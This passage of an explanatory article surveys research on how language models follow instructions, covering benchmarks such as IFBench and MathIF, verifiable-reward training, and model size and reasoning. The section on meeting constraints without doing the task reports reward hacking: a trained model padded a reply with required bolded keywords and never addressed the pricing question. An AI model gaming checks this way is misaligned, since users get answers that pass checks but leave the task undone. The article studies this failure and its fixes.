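| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 41.3 | Qwen |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 39.2 | Liquid AI |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | 34.1 | Liquid AI |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 21.0 | Qwen |

On IFBench, two models with 4B parameters or fewer scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude models, and both beat the previous year's scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That doesn't mean they follow instructions as well in general, because IFBench has at most two constraints per prompt. In Vasileva's tests, which had up to twelve constraints per prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 came second of 15 models.

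The developers' figures also need some caution. Liquid AI measured 48.4% for Qwen3.5-4B, almost 11 points less than Qwen did. The two companies may have used different settings, such as how long the model could reason, but a difference this large is enough to change how the small models rank.

Within the Qwen3.5 family, scores rose steeply from 0.8B to 4B and more slowly from 4B to 9B. Among the leading models, scores varied more by developer than by version. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper and presumably smaller model, did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the three Claude models were within 5 points of each other. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, whom Ai2 interviewed, thinks this is because AI companies concentrate on training for coding and tool use, which rarely improves instruction following.

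If so, a small team should be able to get good results by training a model directly to follow instructions. The University of Kentucky's *KOS-V4-Instruct* is a 3B model that a small group trained from scratch with a fraction of the data and computation used for commercial models. Its makers say it follows instructions about as well as the original ChatGPT.

### An 8B model at each stage of training

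*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* lets readers follow one model, Tülu 3 8B, through its training. Tülu 3 8B is an open model from Ai2, based on Llama 3.1. Ai2 trained it first on example responses, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

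The IFBench researchers then trained the model with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the response. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers to general requests with those of a fixed reference model.

| Latest stage of training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
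| Reinforcement learning on verifiable constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The paper's introduction gives the final IFBench score as 45.9, but its results tables give 44.6.

Preference tuning improved general answers the most but added only about 5 points on IFBench, while reinforcement learning on constraints added 19. The released version of Tülu 3 had also received some training with verifiable rewards after preference tuning, yet it scored just 28.9 on IFBench, so the kind of reward alone does not explain the improvement.

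The researchers made the training prompts by adding constraints to ordinary requests. The constraints came from IFEval and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. They used a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a program scored them.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then made the responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, it does not need the value function that PPO used to train InstructGPT. The training took about a day on eight graphics processors, which many small teams can afford.

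### How the reward works

For a prompt with n constraints, the reward is:

reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here vᵢ is the program's result for constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ set how much that constraint counts. Suppose a request has five constraints, every multiplier and weight is 1, and the program gives 1 for each constraint the response meets and 0 for each it doesn't. A response that meets four constraints gets a reward of 4, and one that meets two gets 2. The model can therefore learn from partial success even if none of its responses meets all five.

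Models did better on both IFEval and IFBench after training on prompts with several constraints each. This held for up to five or six constraints per prompt, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

One likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses get the same reward. A model that meets a constraint 98% of the time will meet it in all 16 responses to about 72% of prompts (0.98^16). If each prompt has five such constraints and failures are independent, all 16 responses will be perfect for only about 20% of prompts (0.98^80). Combining constraints also makes it harder for the model to rely on a fixed way of meeting each one, since that may break another. The experiments did not test either explanation.

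The range of values used in training for each constraint also mattered. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

The programs could also supply pairs of good and bad responses for preference tuning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. With the same prompts and starting models, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval than those trained with preference tuning, but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench. Unlike reinforcement learning, preference tuning needs a good response in advance, and suitable pairs were hard to find because the five models that wrote the responses mostly passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones.

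The better of the two reinforcement-learning runs scored 89.7 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench. The final model in the table above scored less than 3 points higher on IFEval but 14 points higher on IFBench. So even for one model under similar training, IFEval scores are a poor guide to how well it follows unfamiliar constraints.

The method worked better on IFBench when the researchers started from base models and had them reason before answering. Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.1 and Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7, higher than most leading models at the time. On IFEval, both did slightly worse than models that had already had other tuning. Their abilities were also narrow. The Qwen model scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval and solved only 15% of a set of school maths problems because it had no other tuning.

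This training may mostly make models more consistent at something they can already do. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave the supervised version of Tülu 3 up to 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. Its success rate was over 20% higher than with one attempt, so it could often write a correct response, but not reliably.

### Meeting the constraints without doing the task

As the model in the table learned to follow constraints, its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores for maths and general knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points. The quality of its answers therefore declined more than its knowledge did.

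One training prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, four particular keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. The model filled its reply with repetitions of the required words in bold and did not work on the pricing problem. The program checked only the constraints, so solving the problem would not have raised the model's score.

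Yoon and colleagues later found the same failure in leading models. In the IFBench experiments, GPT-4.1 rated how well responses answered the request with the constraints removed. It gave higher ratings to the model from before reinforcement learning, although that model met fewer constraints. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a tiramisu recipe that can't use any word twice will be worse. But when a model repeats keywords, a better response could have met the same constraints.

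### Adding a judgement of quality

The researchers tried to prevent this by adding a reward model. If V is the reward from the program and S is the reward model's score, the combined reward F is:

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

They chose 7 because it was about the reward model's average score. For a single constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it gets 2, a poor answer that meets it, such as a list of keywords, gets 0.5, and any answer that breaks it gets 0. The model can therefore get four times the score of a keyword list by also answering the question well.

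| Training after preference tuning | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program's reward alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program's reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* describes the scores for following constraints as slightly lower, which understates a drop of almost 15 points. The training settings differed, so the combined reward may not have caused the whole drop.

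Peng and colleagues had a different solution, called VerIF. Like the first method, it uses programs for "hard" constraints, such as length, format and keywords. For "soft" constraints, such as style or content, it uses QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as a judge. The reward is the average of two results:

reward = (hard + soft) / 2

Each result is 1 if the response meets all the constraints of that kind and 0 otherwise. A response that includes every keyword but ignores the required style and content gets at most 0.5.

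To build the 22,000 training instructions, the researchers started with existing responses and had a language model describe constraints that each response already met. This avoids most impossible or unnatural combinations of constraints. The instructions have 6.2 constraints on average.

| | IFEval | AlpacaEval | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised tuning | 68.4 | 7.9 | 78.8 |
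| The same model after VerIF | 84.5 | 22.0 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3 as released | 79.7 | 39.9 | 88.4 |

VerIF improved all three scores, but this does not show that it avoids the drop in general answer quality from training on constraints. It started from a model with a very low AlpacaEval score, whereas the IFBench researchers started from one that preference tuning had already improved. The released Tülu 3, also preference-tuned, still gave much better general answers than the VerIF model. In a more informative test, a 7B reasoning model gained almost 16 points on IFEval from VerIF and lost only about 1 point on AlpacaEval.

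The judge is also often wrong. On a set of response pairs, Peng and colleagues found that QwQ-32B alone identified the response that followed the instruction better 37% of the time. Programs alone did so 49% of the time, and the two together only 58%. Training with both still worked better than training with either alone. A 7B judge they trained for this purpose gave results comparable to QwQ-32B's, so the method doesn't need a large model at every step.

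### Where a larger model still helps

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,200 instructions at four levels of difficulty. Level I instructions have one or two constraints of a single type, and Level IV instructions have four to eight that cover content, format, language and length. Average accuracy fell from 81% at Level I to 37% at Level IV.

| Accuracy (%) | Level I | Level IV | All levels |
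|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 12.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.0 | 36.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7 | 31.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.0 | 33.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 34.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 87.0 | 36.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 86.0 | 40.7 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 86.3 | 46.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.3 | 44.7 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 45.0 | 64.0 |

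Llama 3.1 70B was about three times as accurate as the smaller Llama model at Level IV. Yet Qwen3-8B, a newer model, did almost as well overall as Llama 3.1 70B. Better training may therefore improve instruction following as much as having eight or nine times as many parameters.

Ye and colleagues noted two cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed 13 fewer instructions out of 1,200 than Qwen3-14B, and GPT-4o followed 6 fewer than GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggested that an alignment tax might be the cause, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that size made little difference in these cases than that it did harm.

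With reasoning, larger Qwen3 models did steadily better, mostly at the harder levels. All three models did equally well at Level I, so a user with simple requests would notice little difference between them. At Level IV, the 32B model scored 10 points higher than the 8B model.

### Does reasoning training weaken obedience?

Reasoning helped in that experiment, but Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, had found signs that it can hurt. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three constraints, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas, to each of 420 maths problems. They tested 23 reasoning models, and even the best met all the constraints in only about half of its answers.

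That model was Qwen3-14B, at 50.7%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B both scored about 44%, ahead of the 41.4% scored by a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models did better within some families, but a well-trained 4B model could match models many times its size.

Fu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen2.5 models to reason about maths, using examples, reinforcement learning or both. With rewards for correct answers alone, the models followed constraints less often in every case. Most of the declines were only a point or two from a low score. The clearest decline was in the 7B general model, which met all the constraints in 16.0% of answers before training on examples of reasoning and 7.9% afterwards, while its average maths score rose from 13.6 to 23.1.

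Long reasoning may put the instruction too far from the final answer for the model to follow it reliably. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning, just before the model answered. Qwen3-32B then met all of them 59.3% of the time, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The repetition came with a prompt to keep thinking, which may also have affected the results. Still, the model was clearly able to follow many of the constraints it had originally missed.

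Later results suggest that the problem came from training for maths alone, not from reasoning itself. *The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 models on 600 questions from businesses, with instructions about content, format and tone. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 1,202 instructions without its thinking mode and 1,094 with it.

The results of Tripathi and colleagues do not support their conclusion that models with thinking consistently do better than those without. DeepSeek-R1, which uses thinking, broke 1,061 instructions, while GPT-4.1 broke 782 and Claude Sonnet 4 broke 731 without it. Claude also judged its own responses, which may have helped its score. Comparing Gemini with and without thinking is more reliable because the model is otherwise the same, and it broke about 9% fewer instructions with thinking.

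Size seems to have mattered in this test as well, though not much. GPT-5 broke 660 instructions, GPT-5 mini 700 and GPT-5 nano 848. OpenAI has not published their parameter counts, but the names indicate their order by size. GPT-5 nano broke fewer instructions than GPT-4o, which broke 1,121.

Very small models may not follow instructions better when they reason before answering. Qwen reports that thinking raised Qwen3.5-2B's IFEval score from 61.2 to 78.6 but lowered Qwen3.5-0.8B's from 52.1 to 44.0. Thinking also raised the scores of the older Qwen3 models with 1.7B and 4B parameters by about 4 points each. In these two families, at least, a model needs somewhere between 1B and 2B parameters before thinking improves its instruction following.
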